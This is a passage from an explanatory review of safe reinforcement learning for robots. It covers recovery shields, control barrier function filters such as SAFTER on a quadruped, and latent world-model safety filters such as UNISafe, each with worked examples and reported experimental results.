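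The Gaussian process must also start from correct assumptions about how irregular the unknown part of the dynamics is, a requirement that also causes problems for SafeOpt. The safe set was too large after 10 seconds of flight, which shows that a model fitted to little data can be overconfident.

Finally, the dynamics must not change. In Fisac and colleagues' model, the disturbance depends only on the quadrotor's height and speed, so switching on a fan breaks the assumption. Readings from before the change then skew the estimate. For example, a model that averages nine calm readings of 0 with one windy reading of 3 from the same height estimates a disturbance of 0.3. For conditions that change slowly, Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as another input to the Gaussian process, so that older readings count for less.

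### Recoverable states without a full map

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) presents a method that needs only a *backup policy* and an *invariant set*, a region that the system never leaves under that policy. The method therefore avoids computing the largest possible safe set. It also adds a deadline to the usual definition of a recoverable state. After the learner's next action, the backup policy must be able to return the robot to the invariant set within N steps. A state is ε-recoverable if this works with probability at least 1 − ε.

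Before each action, a Gaussian process model of the dynamics predicts a region of likely states for each of the next N steps. The robot takes the learner's action only if all these regions lie within the limits and the last one lies inside the invariant set. Otherwise it follows the backup policy. Because the robot starts in the invariant set and takes a learner's action only after checking that it can return there, it always has a checked way back.

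Each check may be wrong with a small probability, and the theorem adds up these probabilities. With a risk of 0.0001 per step, an episode of 1,000 steps is safe with probability at least 90%. The theorem also requires smooth dynamics, a well-calibrated model and predictions that are close to a normal distribution. In the obstacle-avoidance tasks, Goodall's test rejected a normal distribution at every step from the 12th to the 20th. With 5,000 samples per step, though, the test could have detected quite small departures from normality.

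Goodall tested the shield on ten simulated tasks, with five runs each. The table compares it with CPO, which limits only the expected number of violations.

| Task | Reward with the shield | Safety probability with the shield | Reward with CPO | Safety probability with CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a weak car up a hill | 91.3 | 100% | −30.4 | 99.5% |
| Avoiding a badly placed obstacle | 22.9 | 100% | 15.3 | 93.9% |
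| Balancing a pole at a target speed | 30.7 | 100% | 152.0 | 98.0% |
| Hopping on one leg | 1,000 | 100% | 1,005 | 97.6% |

At the end of training, the shield had a measured safety probability of 100% on all ten tasks. On seven of them, it earned or tied for the highest reward among the methods that were always safe.

The hopping result is less impressive than it looks because the shield intervened at every step. The robot collected its 1,000 points for staying upright, but the learner never got control. The simple backup policy could guarantee a return only from a small region, and Goodall considers finding larger regions for such robots an open problem.

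The figures also come from the end of training. Early on, before the model was well calibrated, the shield failed to prevent some violations. These did no damage in simulation, but a physical robot might not survive long enough for the guarantee to apply.

### Whether the warning comes in time

An online check can prevent a crash only if the robot measures the new conditions while it still has room to react. Suppose the quadrotor in the earlier example is falling at 3 metres per second, and the wind accelerates it downward at 3 metres per second squared, rather than the assumed maximum of 1.5. It now needs 1.5 metres to stop instead of 1. If the check detects the wind at a height of 2 metres, the quadrotor has enough room to stop. If the wind starts when the quadrotor is at 1 metre, the filter is already applying full thrust, so even a faster check could not stop it from hitting the floor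 at about 1.7 metres per second.

Fisac and colleagues' fan probably gave some warning, because its effect grew as the quadrotor descended. In *From Space to Time*, Tonkens, Yip and colleagues (2025) include this kind of gradual change in the calculation. They point out that a filter based only on the currently measured wind isn't safe, since the wind may be stronger a few metres further on. Their filter assumes the disturbance will keep growing at the fastest possible rate. If the disturbance can change by 0.5 m/s² for each metre travelled, a drone flying at 2 m/s has to allow for an increase of 1 m/s² every second.

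This requires a known limit on how sharply the wind varies from place to place, and a fallback region that is safe in any wind, such as open sky above a city. It doesn't cover a gust that hits a hovering drone, because the method treats the wind as fixed at each location.

Recomputing the safe set during operation is now faster, but it is still slower than the controller. In simulations in *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, 2026), the controller ran 50 times a second while the safety values updated one to three times a second. A wheeled robot that discovered obstacles as it drove avoided a collision in nine of ten runs. In the tenth, two successive updates reached the filter late, which may explain the crash. The safety guarantee holds only once the updates have converged, although each round of the faster of the paper's two algorithms can only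 remove unsafe states from the set.

Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, compared learning a drone's disturbance bound during flight with using a fixed worst-case bound. They flew a small drone through a narrowing model canyon, where its own airflow bounced off the walls. With the learned bound, the filter judged an average of 63.1% of the learner's actions in the canyon safe over five flights, compared with 25.0% over five flights with the fixed bound, so the learner got far more practice.

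Hadjiloizou and colleagues base their bound on the drone's recent measurements, so it adapts to patterns such as stronger turbulence deeper in the canyon. They say the method does not directly handle a person abruptly pushing the drone.

The robot has no earlier measurements of a push of that kind to learn from, so it needs enough margin before the push happens. To survive an unannounced downward gust of 3 metres per second squared, the quadrotor in the example needs D = 3 from the start. It must then be at least 1.5 metres high whenever it is falling at 3 metres per second, even in still air.

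## A walking robot that keeps room to stop: SAFTER in unfamiliar obstacle courses

A walking robot needs enough clear floor to stop before it hits an obstacle, just as a falling quadrotor needs enough height to stop its fall. Fisac and colleagues' computer took seconds or minutes to calculate the room needed at every height and speed. A walking robot that keeps meeting new obstacles needs an answer several times a second, so engineers often use a *control barrier function*, which takes less computation. *SAFTER*, published in October 2026, uses this method. Cinun and Hu built it and tested it on a four-legged robot in obstacle courses it had not trained on.

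### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h gives each state a score that is positive if the state is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. The simplest choice is the clearance in metres. The method limits how fast the score may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −α × h

The designer chooses the positive number α. With α = 0.5 per second, a robot 2 metres from a wall may approach it at up to 1 metre per second. At 1 metre the limit is 0.5 metres per second, and at 10 centimetres it is 5 centimetres per second. The clearance always stays at or above h₀ × e^(−αt), where h₀ is its starting value, and this curve never reaches zero. A robot that starts safe and always meets the condition therefore stays safe, which is the central result in *Control Barrier Functions* (2019).

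*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) adapted the idea from Lyapunov functions, which Berkenkamp and colleagues used for their pendulum. Unlike a Lyapunov function, which has to keep falling, a barrier function only has to stay above zero, so the robot can move freely inside the safe set. If the robot ends up outside the set, h is negative and the condition requires h to rise.

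A safety filter based on this condition changes the policy's command as little as possible. Suppose a robot is 1 metre from a wall, α is 0.5, and the policy commands 0.8 metres per second towards the wall and 0.6 along it. The filter cuts the 0.8 to 0.5 and leaves the 0.6 alone. In general, if u is the proposed command and g is the direction in which h rises fastest, the corrected command is

u + g × max(0, −(g·u + αh)) / |g|²

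This version of the formula assumes that the robot moves exactly as commanded.

### Clear of the wall but unable to stop

Real robots take time to slow down. Suppose a robot moving at speed v is commanded to stop, and its speed decays at a rate a, to v × e^(−at) after t seconds. The robot travels v/a metres before stopping. At 1 metre per second with a = 2 per second, it needs half a metre. If it is 0.4 metres from a wall, it has clearance but cannot stop in time, and it will hit the wall at 0.2 metres per second.

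With α = 3, the barrier condition would have allowed this, since it permits 1.2 metres per second at a distance of 0.4 metres. For a single wall straight ahead, the designer could solve the problem by keeping α no larger than a. Turns, command limits and multiple obstacles make it harder. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) points out that a positive h does not guarantee that at least one command within the robot's limits satisfies the condition.

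A common remedy is a *backup controller*, a fixed manoeuvre such as braking, similar to the backup policy in Goodall's shield. The manoeuvre must avoid every obstacle for a set time and end in a *terminal set*, where the robot can remain safe from then on.

The choice of backup manoeuvre affects which positions a filter treats as safe. A robot 0.4 metres from a narrow post might be able to sidestep it even if it cannot brake in time, but a filter whose only backup is braking would treat the position as unsafe. The review *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) notes that these filters also evaluate the policy short-sightedly, because they check the backup manoeuvre rather than what the policy would do next. They can therefore reject a step because the robot could not brake after it, even if the policy would have turned safely.

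### A simulated stop before every command

SAFTER's robot is a Unitree Go2, which is related to the A1 and Go1. A walking controller, trained beforehand and then frozen, moves the legs. A learned policy chooses the robot's forward, sideways and turning speeds ten times a second, and the filter corrects these commands.

A laser scanner sends out 120 rays in all directions and measures distances of up to 5 metres. Each ray that hits something gives an obstacle point. For a point x metres ahead of the robot's centre and y metres to the side, the margin is

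h = x²/0.59² + y²/0.39² − 1

This is positive outside an ellipse that reaches about 24 centimetres beyond the robot's body at the front and sides.

Before each command, the filter simulates a stop in which the commanded speeds decay exponentially at a rate of 8 per second. From the top speed of 2 metres per second, the simulated robot stops in 25 centimetres. The filter calculates the margin for every ray at 20 future times, 0.2 seconds apart, which gives 2,400 margins. The simulated robot has lost 80% of its speed by the first of these times and 96% by the second, so it has almost stopped in most of the later checks.

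The terminal condition applies at the end of the four simulated seconds. All obstacle points must then lie outside a larger ellipse, which extends 60 centimetres further along each axis, and must be further away still if the robot is moving. Cinun and Hu proved that a robot that keeps braking from such a state never leaves the terminal set. The condition is demanding because the larger ellipse reaches 0.99 metres to each side, so a robot standing lengthways between two walls less than 1.99 metres apart fails it even at rest.

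The robot is safe in this model only if every margin is positive, so the filter needs the smallest one. An ordinary minimum changes abruptly when a different obstacle becomes the closest, which makes its slope hard to use. SAFTER replaces it with a *smooth minimum*:

softmin(c₁, …, c_n) = −(1/κ) × ln(e^(−κc₁) + … + e^(−κc_n))

The c's are the margins, and κ sets how closely the result follows the true minimum. With κ = 50, two margins of 0.1 give 0.086. The approximation is cautious because the result is never higher than the true minimum. If every ray hits something, there are 2,760 present, future and terminal margins, and merging them gives a result at most 0.16 below the true minimum.

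Merging the command limits in the same way leaves a single number that represents all the conditions, so one correction of the kind shown above is enough. The filter applies this correction to a target. The commanded speed follows that target with a short delay, closing 55% of the gap in a tenth of a second.

SAFTER's calculation for one robot takes 2.5 milliseconds, compared with 31 milliseconds for a standard optimiser that handles every condition separately. For 100 robots at once, SAFTER still takes 2.5 milliseconds, while the optimiser takes 2.5 seconds. The speed matters because training used 256 simulated robots in parallel.

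### Learning through the correction

SafeExplorer had to avoid crediting a learner with another controller's actions, and a filter that adjusts commands creates a similar problem. SAFTER's value function scores the command the robot carried out. The policy update then accounts for how that command depends on the one the policy proposed.

In the example with α = 0.5, the filter cut the speed towards the wall from 0.8 to 0.5 metres per second. If the policy had proposed 0.9, the robot would still have moved at 0.5, so a small change in the proposed speed towards the wall has no effect. A change in the proposed speed along the wall changes the robot's speed by the same amount. SAFTER's correction has a closed form, so these effects can be calculated exactly.

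To test how much this matters, Cinun and Hu kept the same filter running but trained policies as if every change passed through in full. Success in the hardest unfamiliar course fell from 61.4% to 6.2%.

The simulated stop also sped up learning. SAFTER reached 90% success in training after 4.1 million steps, equivalent to about 113 hours of walking. That was 31% fewer steps than the same learning algorithm needed without a filter. Two filters that checked only current clearance needed 5 to 7% more steps than no filter at all.

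### CBF-RL, a policy meant to work without its filter

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025), one of the comparison methods, trains a policy with a filter based on the robot's current clearance from obstacles. It also penalises the policy for needing corrections, so that the robot can later work without the filter.

In a two-dimensional navigation test, a policy trained with the filter but without the penalty reached the goal in 98.8% of trials with the filter on. With the filter off, its success rate fell to 38.7%, compared with 51.4% for a policy trained without a filter. Training with both the filter and the penalty raised the success rate with the filter off to 92.7%. Yang and colleagues also used the method on a real humanoid robot, which avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with no filter running.

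### Success in five unfamiliar layouts

SAFTER trained on five maps, each 15 metres square, with round obstacles 0.6 metres in radius. On these maps the robot reached its goal in 99.7% of attempts with the filter on and 95.1% with it off. Cinun and Hu then tested it, without retraining, on three new simulated courses (500 attempts each) and two real layouts (30 attempts each).

| Course | What changed | SAFTER | Matched filter without the closed form | Filter on present clearance | CBF-RL |
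|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low shift | More obstacles, still in rows; start and goal swapped | 98.8% | 99.4% | 69.0% | 61.2% |
| Medium shift | Narrower passages between rows | 88.6% | 75.0% | 48.4% | 46.2% |
| High shift | Different obstacle sizes, a square obstacle, even tighter gaps | 61.4% | 67.4% | 33.8% | 31.0% |
| Real layout 1 | Physical robot and obstacles | 73.3% | not tested | 56.7% | 63.3% |
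| Real layout 2 | Obstacles rearranged | 76.7% | not tested | 16.7% | 0% |

In simulation, SAFTER succeeded 28 to 40 percentage points more often than the filter on present clearance. Performance on familiar maps did not reliably predict these results. SEA-Nav, another learned navigation method, succeeded in 91.2% of attempts on the training maps but never in the hardest course.

The matched filter uses the same simulated stop and merged margin as SAFTER, but finds the correction with a numerical optimiser instead of a closed-form formula. It did better than SAFTER in the hardest course and much worse in the medium one. If the attempts were independent, the six-point gap in the hardest course would arise by chance about one time in 20. Since both filters aim for the same correction, the gaps in opposite directions probably reflect differences between the trained policies. The simulated stop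 therefore explains most of the gain in robustness, and the clearest benefit of the closed-form formula is speed.

On the first real layout, SAFTER succeeded 22 times in 30 and CBF-RL 19 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the second, SAFTER succeeded 23 times and the next best method five times.

The robot's caution slowed it down. Its successful runs in the medium course averaged 28 seconds, compared with 25 for the filter based on present clearance, although its paths were only about 1% longer.

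SAFTER's training also included a small penalty for each correction, and removing the penalty made the robot safer in all three simulated courses. In the hardest course, success rose from 61.4% to 76.2%, and failures (collisions, falls and contact with the boundary wall) fell from 38.6% to 20.6%. In the medium course, failures fell from 11.4% to 1.8%. In the easiest course, failures fell from 1.2% to 0.2%, but the robot ran out of time more often, so success fell from 98.8% to 95.6%.

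A likely explanation is that the penalty trains the policy to take routes that need few corrections on the training maps, and this behavior doesn't carry over to other obstacles. CBF-RL needs the penalty because its robot eventually works without a filter. For a robot that keeps its filter, learning to avoid corrections may do more harm than good.

### Why the theorem can hold while the robot crashes

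SAFTER has a safety theorem, but more than a third of the attempts in the hardest course failed. Under the theorem, the merged margin never becomes negative if it starts at zero or above and the barrier condition holds at every instant. The theorem applies to a simplified model, and the robot can depart from that model in several ways.

The filter acts only ten times a second, so at top speed the robot covers 20 centimetres between corrections. The simulated stop also has gaps between checks, and the robot travels another 20 centimetres before the first check at 0.2 seconds. These gaps do little harm when the robot heads straight for a wall, because it is closest to the wall at the end of the stop, but a turning robot could clip a corner between two checks.

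Yang and colleagues found that acting in steps loosens the safety bound, but by less as the steps get shorter. They consider steps of up to about 0.01 seconds short enough for the continuous theory to apply directly, but SAFTER's steps are ten times as long.

The model also treats the robot as a flat shape that moves exactly as commanded. It leaves out the legs, which could slip or catch on something, and the filter uses the commanded speed, not the measured one.

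Sensing is a further limit. An obstacle hidden behind another can come into view at close range, and at 5 metres the rays are 26 centimetres apart, so a thin post could stand between them. The sensing range itself is sufficient. Derajić's condition for filters that rely on local sensing is that the sensing distance, minus what the robot travels between updates, must exceed the room it needs to avoid an obstacle. For the Go2 that leaves 4.8 metres, far more than it needs to stop.

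During each calculation, the filter treats all obstacle points as fixed for the full four seconds, although a person could cross the robot's path in that time.

Finally, the theorem doesn't apply if the merged margin is negative at the start, as it is in a gap narrower than about 2 metres. This may have contributed to the failures in the medium and hardest courses, which both had narrower passages than the training maps.

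### A floor on which the robot brakes more slowly

Suppose a filter assumes that speed decays at 2 per second, but on a smooth floor the rate is only 1. A robot walking at 1 metre per second then needs 1 metre to stop instead of half a metre. If it is 0.7 metres from a wall, the filter calculates that it has 0.2 metres to spare, but the robot hits the wall at 0.3 metres per second.

SAFTER's filter could not detect this kind of error directly, because the commanded speed decays on schedule whatever the feet do. But its large terminal ellipse would help in front of a flat wall. A robot walking at 2 metres per second has a calculated stopping distance of 25 centimetres, plus 60 centimetres of reserve. It could use all 85 centimetres before the wall entered the smaller ellipse, so the true decay rate could fall from 8 per second to about 2.4. The robot would not have this reserve in a narrow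 gap.

Cinun and Hu changed the obstacles in their simulated courses but not the floor, and they leave uneven terrain and moving obstacles to future work.

In *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*, Daş, van Wijk and colleagues (2026) explicitly account for unknown properties of the robot. Their filter simulates the backup manoeuvre using the best current estimate of those properties, then tightens the safety conditions according to how wrong the estimate could be. If the decay rate were known only to lie between 1 and 2 per second, a robot walking at 1 metre per second would have to keep 1 metre free. The proof of safety depends on valid limits for the error in the estimate.

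A safety filter can still work after a moderate loss of grip. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports tests at 4 metres per second on 16 obstacle layouts, with the friction coefficient set to 1 in all models. When the true coefficient was 0.85, the planner alone was unsafe on three layouts and the filtered system on none. At 0.70, the planner alone was unsafe on seven layouts and the filtered system on one, a difference that would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The filtered system also reached its goal on 11 layouts at 0.70, compared with six for the planner alone.

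### Filters and policies that coped with new obstacle sizes

Not every filter declines as SAFTER did in the harder courses. Derajić trained two filters on the results of reachability analysis and tested them on a simulated quadrotor. During training, the obstacles were cylinders 0.5 metres in radius. When the radius varied from 0.2 to 1 metre, one filter's success rate fell from 91.5% to 90.5%, and the other's fell from 90.5% to 88.5%. The success rate of a hand-tuned barrier function fell from 58.5% to 45.0%.

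Both learned filters generate a new safety function from each map of the robot's surroundings, so they adjust to obstacles of other sizes. SAFTER's policy had learned behavior that could become unsuitable in new surroundings, while the quadrotor's main controller had none and ignored obstacles. SAFTER's hardest course also changed the obstacles' shapes and the gaps between them, as well as their sizes. The two sets of results therefore suggest that some of SAFTER's failures came from the policy, but they don't show that either filter is better.

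The training reward can also make a policy less sensitive to obstacle size. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) compares policies trained with and without a reward term based on a potential field, which acts like a repulsive force around each obstacle. When the obstacle radius grew from 3 to 5.5 centimetres, with part of the observation hidden from the policies, safe success fell from 92.5% to 9.5% without the term and from 94.3% to 89.4% with it.

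### How far ahead a learned filter should look

Predicting further ahead is not always better when a network has to learn the prediction. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained a group of networks to estimate whether a simulated Go2 would stay upright for a set number of steps. They trained on flat ground and tested with stronger pushes and on uneven ground.

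Looking 25 steps (half a second) ahead worked best. At 50 steps, the networks were harder to train and tended to be too cautious in unfamiliar conditions, so the filter interfered more and the robot performed worse. SAFTER can look four seconds ahead because it calculates the stop from a formula, and its simulated robot is almost at rest after half a second anyway.

Ju and colleagues also make the correction weaker when the networks disagree. They divide it by |g|² + σ²/λ instead of |g|², where σ measures the disagreement and λ is a fixed weight. If the two terms are equal, the filter makes half the usual correction. SEVI intervenes more when uncertainty is high, handing control to a recovery policy. A weaker correction makes sense if the networks may be wrong about which direction is safer, but it leaves more control with a policy that may be just as unreliable. As a precaution, the filter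 bases its safety estimate on the most pessimistic networks. In tests with noisy commands, pushes and uneven ground, the robot completed more runs with this filter than with a learned barrier that covered only the next step.

### When the filter itself takes a policy off familiar ground

SAFTER's policy trained with its filter on, so its training included the positions that the filter's corrections led to. When a filter is added only after training, its corrections can push a robot arm outside the training data, as Huang and colleagues found with the sponge task in November 2026.

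The same happened when π0.5 had to close a drawer. The unfiltered arm finished in nine of 20 runs but collided in all of them, while the filtered arm never collided and finished once. With demonstrations of several ways around an obstacle, the filtered arm finished in 18 runs.

The filtered arm finished in 15 runs when people had demonstrated curved and offset paths to the drawer, so the demonstrations didn't need to include an obstacle in the way. A filter that only brakes along the planned path would also keep the arm in familiar positions, but it could not move the arm around an obstacle.

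The benefit persisted when obstacles had new sizes, types or positions. Policies trained on varied demonstrations had success rates at least 20 percentage points higher than those trained on direct paths, and no arm collided while the filter was on. Varied demonstrations could not replace the filter, because without it the arm avoided collisions in only 35% to 50% of runs on the sponge task with unfamiliar obstacles.

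## Preventing spills and toppled blocks with a learned model

SAFTER's filter starts from distances, which a laser scanner can measure, but no sensor measures how close an open bag of sweets is to spilling. That depends on where the sweets lie, how the bag folds and how fast the gripper is moving, and a camera cannot see through the bag. Even with all this information, someone would still have to write equations for how the soft bag, the gripper and dozens of loose sweets push against one another.

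Spilling sweets or toppling a tower of blocks is also irreversible for a robot that cannot put them back. Anybody can recognise either failure in a photograph, so Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, defined failure with labelled images and used a learned model to find which actions lead to it.

### A safety value for imagined futures

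The *latent safety filter* has three learned parts. An *encoder* compresses camera images into a list of numbers called the *latent state*. A *world model* predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action. A *classifier* ℓ is trained to score latent states above zero for safe images and below zero for images of a failure.

The classifier recognises a spill only once sweets are on the table, which is too late. The filter therefore computes a reachability value, as Fisac and colleagues did for their quadrotor, with the classifier's score in place of clearance:

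V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′) }

Here z is the current latent state and z′ is the predicted state after an action. V is the lowest score on the robot's path if it acts as well as possible from now on. Suppose the robot has just yanked up the closed end of the bag. The image still looks safe and scores 0.6, but the sweets fall out in every predicted future. Even in the best of these futures the score drops to −0.4, so V is −0.4.

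The latent state in the sweets experiment has about 98,000 numbers, far too many for the kind of grid Fisac and colleagues used, so Nakamura and colleagues approximated V with reinforcement learning. All the trial and error took place inside the world model. The training also produced a fallback policy that chooses the actions with the highest V, so, unlike SEVI, the method didn't need people to demonstrate recoveries.

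The fallback policy takes over whenever a proposed action would lead to a predicted state in which V is at or below a threshold.

In a simulated test, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not topple them, so a rule requiring it to keep its distance from them would have made the task impossible. In one recorded failure, V was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier gave a negative score only at step 28, when they had fallen.

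Over 50 runs, the filter cut the share of runs with a toppled block from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%. A SQRL-style safety critic, trained with the same world model, was much more sensitive to its threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, a block fell in 28% of runs. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 reduced this to 22%, but the arm left the task unfinished in 70% of runs.

### The bag of sweets

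For the physical test, Nakamura and colleagues recorded a Franka arm handling an open bag of Skittles 1,300 times. The arm moved at random in 1,000 recordings. In another 150, a person used the arm to pick up the bag without spilling any, and in the last 150 the bag spilled. The researchers labelled the images of spills by hand.

The researchers first filtered a human operator's commands. When the operator pulled the bag's closed end up sharply, sweets spilled without the filter, but with it the fallback policy overrode the pull. The filter also slowed the operator's side-to-side swings, and it did not intervene when the operator lifted the bag by its open end. These were individual demonstrations, so they give no failure rate.

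The next test used two policies trained on human demonstrations. To produce a weak policy, people lifted the bag by its closed end 100 times with the opening sealed on the inside, so the policy learned a movement that empties an open bag. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, a gap that would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

The remaining spills were also smaller. Three of the four lost a single sweet and the fourth lost 24% of the bag's contents, whereas the unfiltered policy often lost about 85%. A strong policy, which lifted the bag by its middle, dropped one sweet in 15 runs with or without the filter.

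The researchers then replayed a movement known to cause a spill, using bags and a background that were not in the training data. The filter prevented spills with green and purple Skittles bags and with a black cloth over the table. It failed with Classic and Peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. With the Classic bag, it started to intervene before the sweets fell but could not prevent the spill.

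So the filter handled a change in appearance but not a change in dynamics. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that this is because their pre-trained image encoder represents differently coloured bags similarly, while the part of the model that predicts movement was trained on only one kind of bag.

### Learning to prevent failures by causing them

Like Recovery RL, a latent safety filter needs recorded failures, because it can protect only against outcomes that its world model can predict. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) notes that safety-relevant failures are rare, costly or unsafe to collect on hardware.

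Without such examples, the model may predict a safe outcome for a dangerous action. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, demonstrated this with a simulated car that had to avoid a rectangular area. The car never entered the area in the training data, and the model predicted that if it did, it would jump to a safe place outside. *When World Models Lie* (2026) points out that such optimistic predictions make the safety value overconfident and delay intervention.

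Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, found that false predictions of this kind occur mostly where training data are sparse. They trained a world model on 200 simulated tasks, then collected more data where its predictions were likely to be worst. As few as 50 new trajectories were enough to adapt the model to an unfamiliar task. Collecting data this way works well in a simulator, but a real robot may have little data about a situation because people kept it away from danger.

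Seo and colleagues tested how much risky data a filter needs by combining 1,000 careful trajectories of the simulated car with varying numbers of random ones, some of which hit an obstacle. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the filter's accuracy on safe states and its accuracy on unsafe ones. The latent safety filter scored 50% with no random trajectories, no better than guessing. It scored 79% with ten and 97% with 500.

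Another approach is to generate failures artificially. *FailureGen* (2026) describes a system that transfers the movements from failed runs into recordings of successful ones. With 75 of these synthetic clips added to its training data, a detector recognised 33 of 36 real failures, up from 28. But the detector recognises failures already under way and does not prevent them. The system also needs some failed movements to copy.

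### UNISafe: treating uncertain predictions as failures

Seo and colleagues' own method, UNISafe, treats a step as a failure if the world model's prediction for it is too uncertain. To measure uncertainty, they trained an ensemble of small networks (five for the block tasks and ten for the car) to predict the next latent state. As with Leave No Trace's Q-functions, disagreement between the networks suggests a lack of data.

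Each network predicts a mean and a standard deviation, which covers randomness in the outcome, such as how far a block slides. UNISafe separates this randomness from disagreement by taking the entropy of the pooled predictions, a measure of how spread out they are, and subtracting the average entropy of the individual predictions. For two networks that predict a single number, with means Δ apart and the same standard deviation σ, the result is

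u = −ln[ (1 + e^(−Δ²/(4σ²))) / 2 ]

With Δ = 2 and σ = 1, the uncertainty u is 0.38. With σ = 4, it is only 0.03, because a gap of 2 is small compared with the noise both networks predict.

UNISafe checks the state and action together rather than the predicted result. The car in the earlier example jumped to an ordinary-looking place, so checking only the result could have missed the error. In a test with no failures in the training data, UNISafe recognised 95% of unsafe states, while a filter that checked only the familiarity of latent states recognised 56%.

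The method then replaces the classifier's score with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where ε is the uncertainty threshold and κ is a positive constant. The score is negative if the classifier recognises a failure or if u is above ε. The fallback policy therefore learns to avoid both known failures and unfamiliar steps. If the fallback action is also too uncertain, the robot stops and asks for help.

### What the calibration guarantees

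Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of ε. In the test without failure data, raising ε by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states recognised from 95% to 43%. Lowering it by 0.3 cut the share of safe states recognised from 93% to 85%.

Seo and colleagues set ε by *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses held-back examples to choose a threshold with a known error rate. For a block-tower task, they held back 30 recordings and found, for each one, the level of uncertainty that 90% of its steps did not exceed. They then sorted the 30 levels from lowest to highest and set ε to the 28th.

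If a new recording comes from the same source as these 30, its level is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 31. The chance that it is no higher than ε is therefore 28/31, or just over 90%. So even if the networks predict badly, there is at least a 90% chance that UNISafe will accept at least 90% of the steps in a new but familiar run.

The guarantee limits false alarms on familiar steps, but it does not ensure that UNISafe will detect dangerous new ones, because the threshold depends only on familiar recordings. An infinitely high threshold would accept every step and still satisfy the guarantee. UNISafe detects an unfamiliar danger only if the networks' predictions differ enough, and they can all be wrong in the same way.

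Calibrating on failures gives a different guarantee. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user show the robot an image of what to avoid, such as objects in a certain part of a table. It sets the filter's threshold using pairs of images labelled as showing similar failures, so that the filter recognises a new failure of this kind with a chosen probability. But this again requires examples of failures, and the guarantee covers only new failures from the same source as those examples.

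### Plucking a block and playing Jenga

In one simulated test by Seo and colleagues, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. They trained the main filters on 3,000 recordings, both safe and unsafe, and tested each filter from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Failures | Successes | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
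| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| Uncertainty filter trained only on successes | 28% | 71% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with a simpler uncertainty measure | 18% | 54% | 28% | 51% |

The filter trained only on successes did about as well as the latent safety filter, which had learned from failures. UNISafe, which combines failure data with an uncertainty estimate, did better than either. The simpler uncertainty measure in the last row, which does not distinguish a lack of data from randomness, led to slightly fewer failures but left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished.

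In a harder version, the blocks varied in size, weight and friction. The failure rate was 52% without a filter, 49% with the latent safety filter and 22% with UNISafe.

In the physical test, a Franka arm played Jenga and had to pull a block from a tower and place it on top. The training data consisted of 480 successful attempts, 90 failures and 150 recordings of random movements that never touched the tower. When a human operator controlled the arm, UNISafe allowed the careful tilting and pulling that the task requires and overrode erratic movements.

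Seo and colleagues then replayed 50 recorded movements that had made the tower collapse. The tower collapsed again in 82% of the replays with the latent safety filter and in 8% with UNISafe. UNISafe overrode 19% of the steps and the latent safety filter overrode 8%, even though the researchers had raised that filter's threshold to make it intervene earlier. Since all 50 movements were dangerous, the test does not measure how often UNISafe would block a safe one.

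UNISafe kept working when the target block had a new colour. The robot stopped when the camera image differed greatly from the training data. Seo and colleagues say the model cannot reliably filter actions on a tower with an entirely different arrangement of blocks, but it can detect that the arrangement is unfamiliar. They also assume no unknown disturbance occurs while the robot is working.

### Planning for the worst plausible outcome

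UNISafe evaluates a familiar action by its expected outcome, but the same action can have different outcomes. For example, a fried egg may slide off a spatula or flip over, depending on how oily the surface is. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) therefore presents a filter that plans for the worst plausible outcome, using conformal prediction to set the limits of what is plausible.

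Their method cut the failure rate from 44% to 13% on a real robot arm that served eggs from spatulas with three different surfaces. In simulation, they replayed 100 successful pouring movements under 20 combinations of physical properties.

| Filter | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 33% |
| Worst case, without the limit on unfamiliar predictions | 6% | 5% |
| Worst plausible case | 11% | 34% |

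Without the limit, the filter prevented nearly all failures but also nearly all successes, because it guarded against physically impossible accidents. Seo and Bajcsy note that their method cannot anticipate outcomes the world model has not learned to represent, so it still needs data on failures.

### When the filter has to refuse safe actions

A filter may also refuse safe actions because its latent state lacks the information to tell them from dangerous ones. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested this with an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. The camera could not show which until rice fell out. In tests with a filled bottle, a model that used only camera images put the risk of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one.

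The researchers then used 50 spills to calibrate two filters, one that used only camera images and one that also used a touch sensor on the gripper. They aimed to let through about 12% of the pours that would cause a spill.

| Bottle | Pours allowed: camera only | Pours allowed: camera and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Filled, so pouring causes a spill | 14% | 14% |
| Empty, so pouring is harmless | 18% | 60% |

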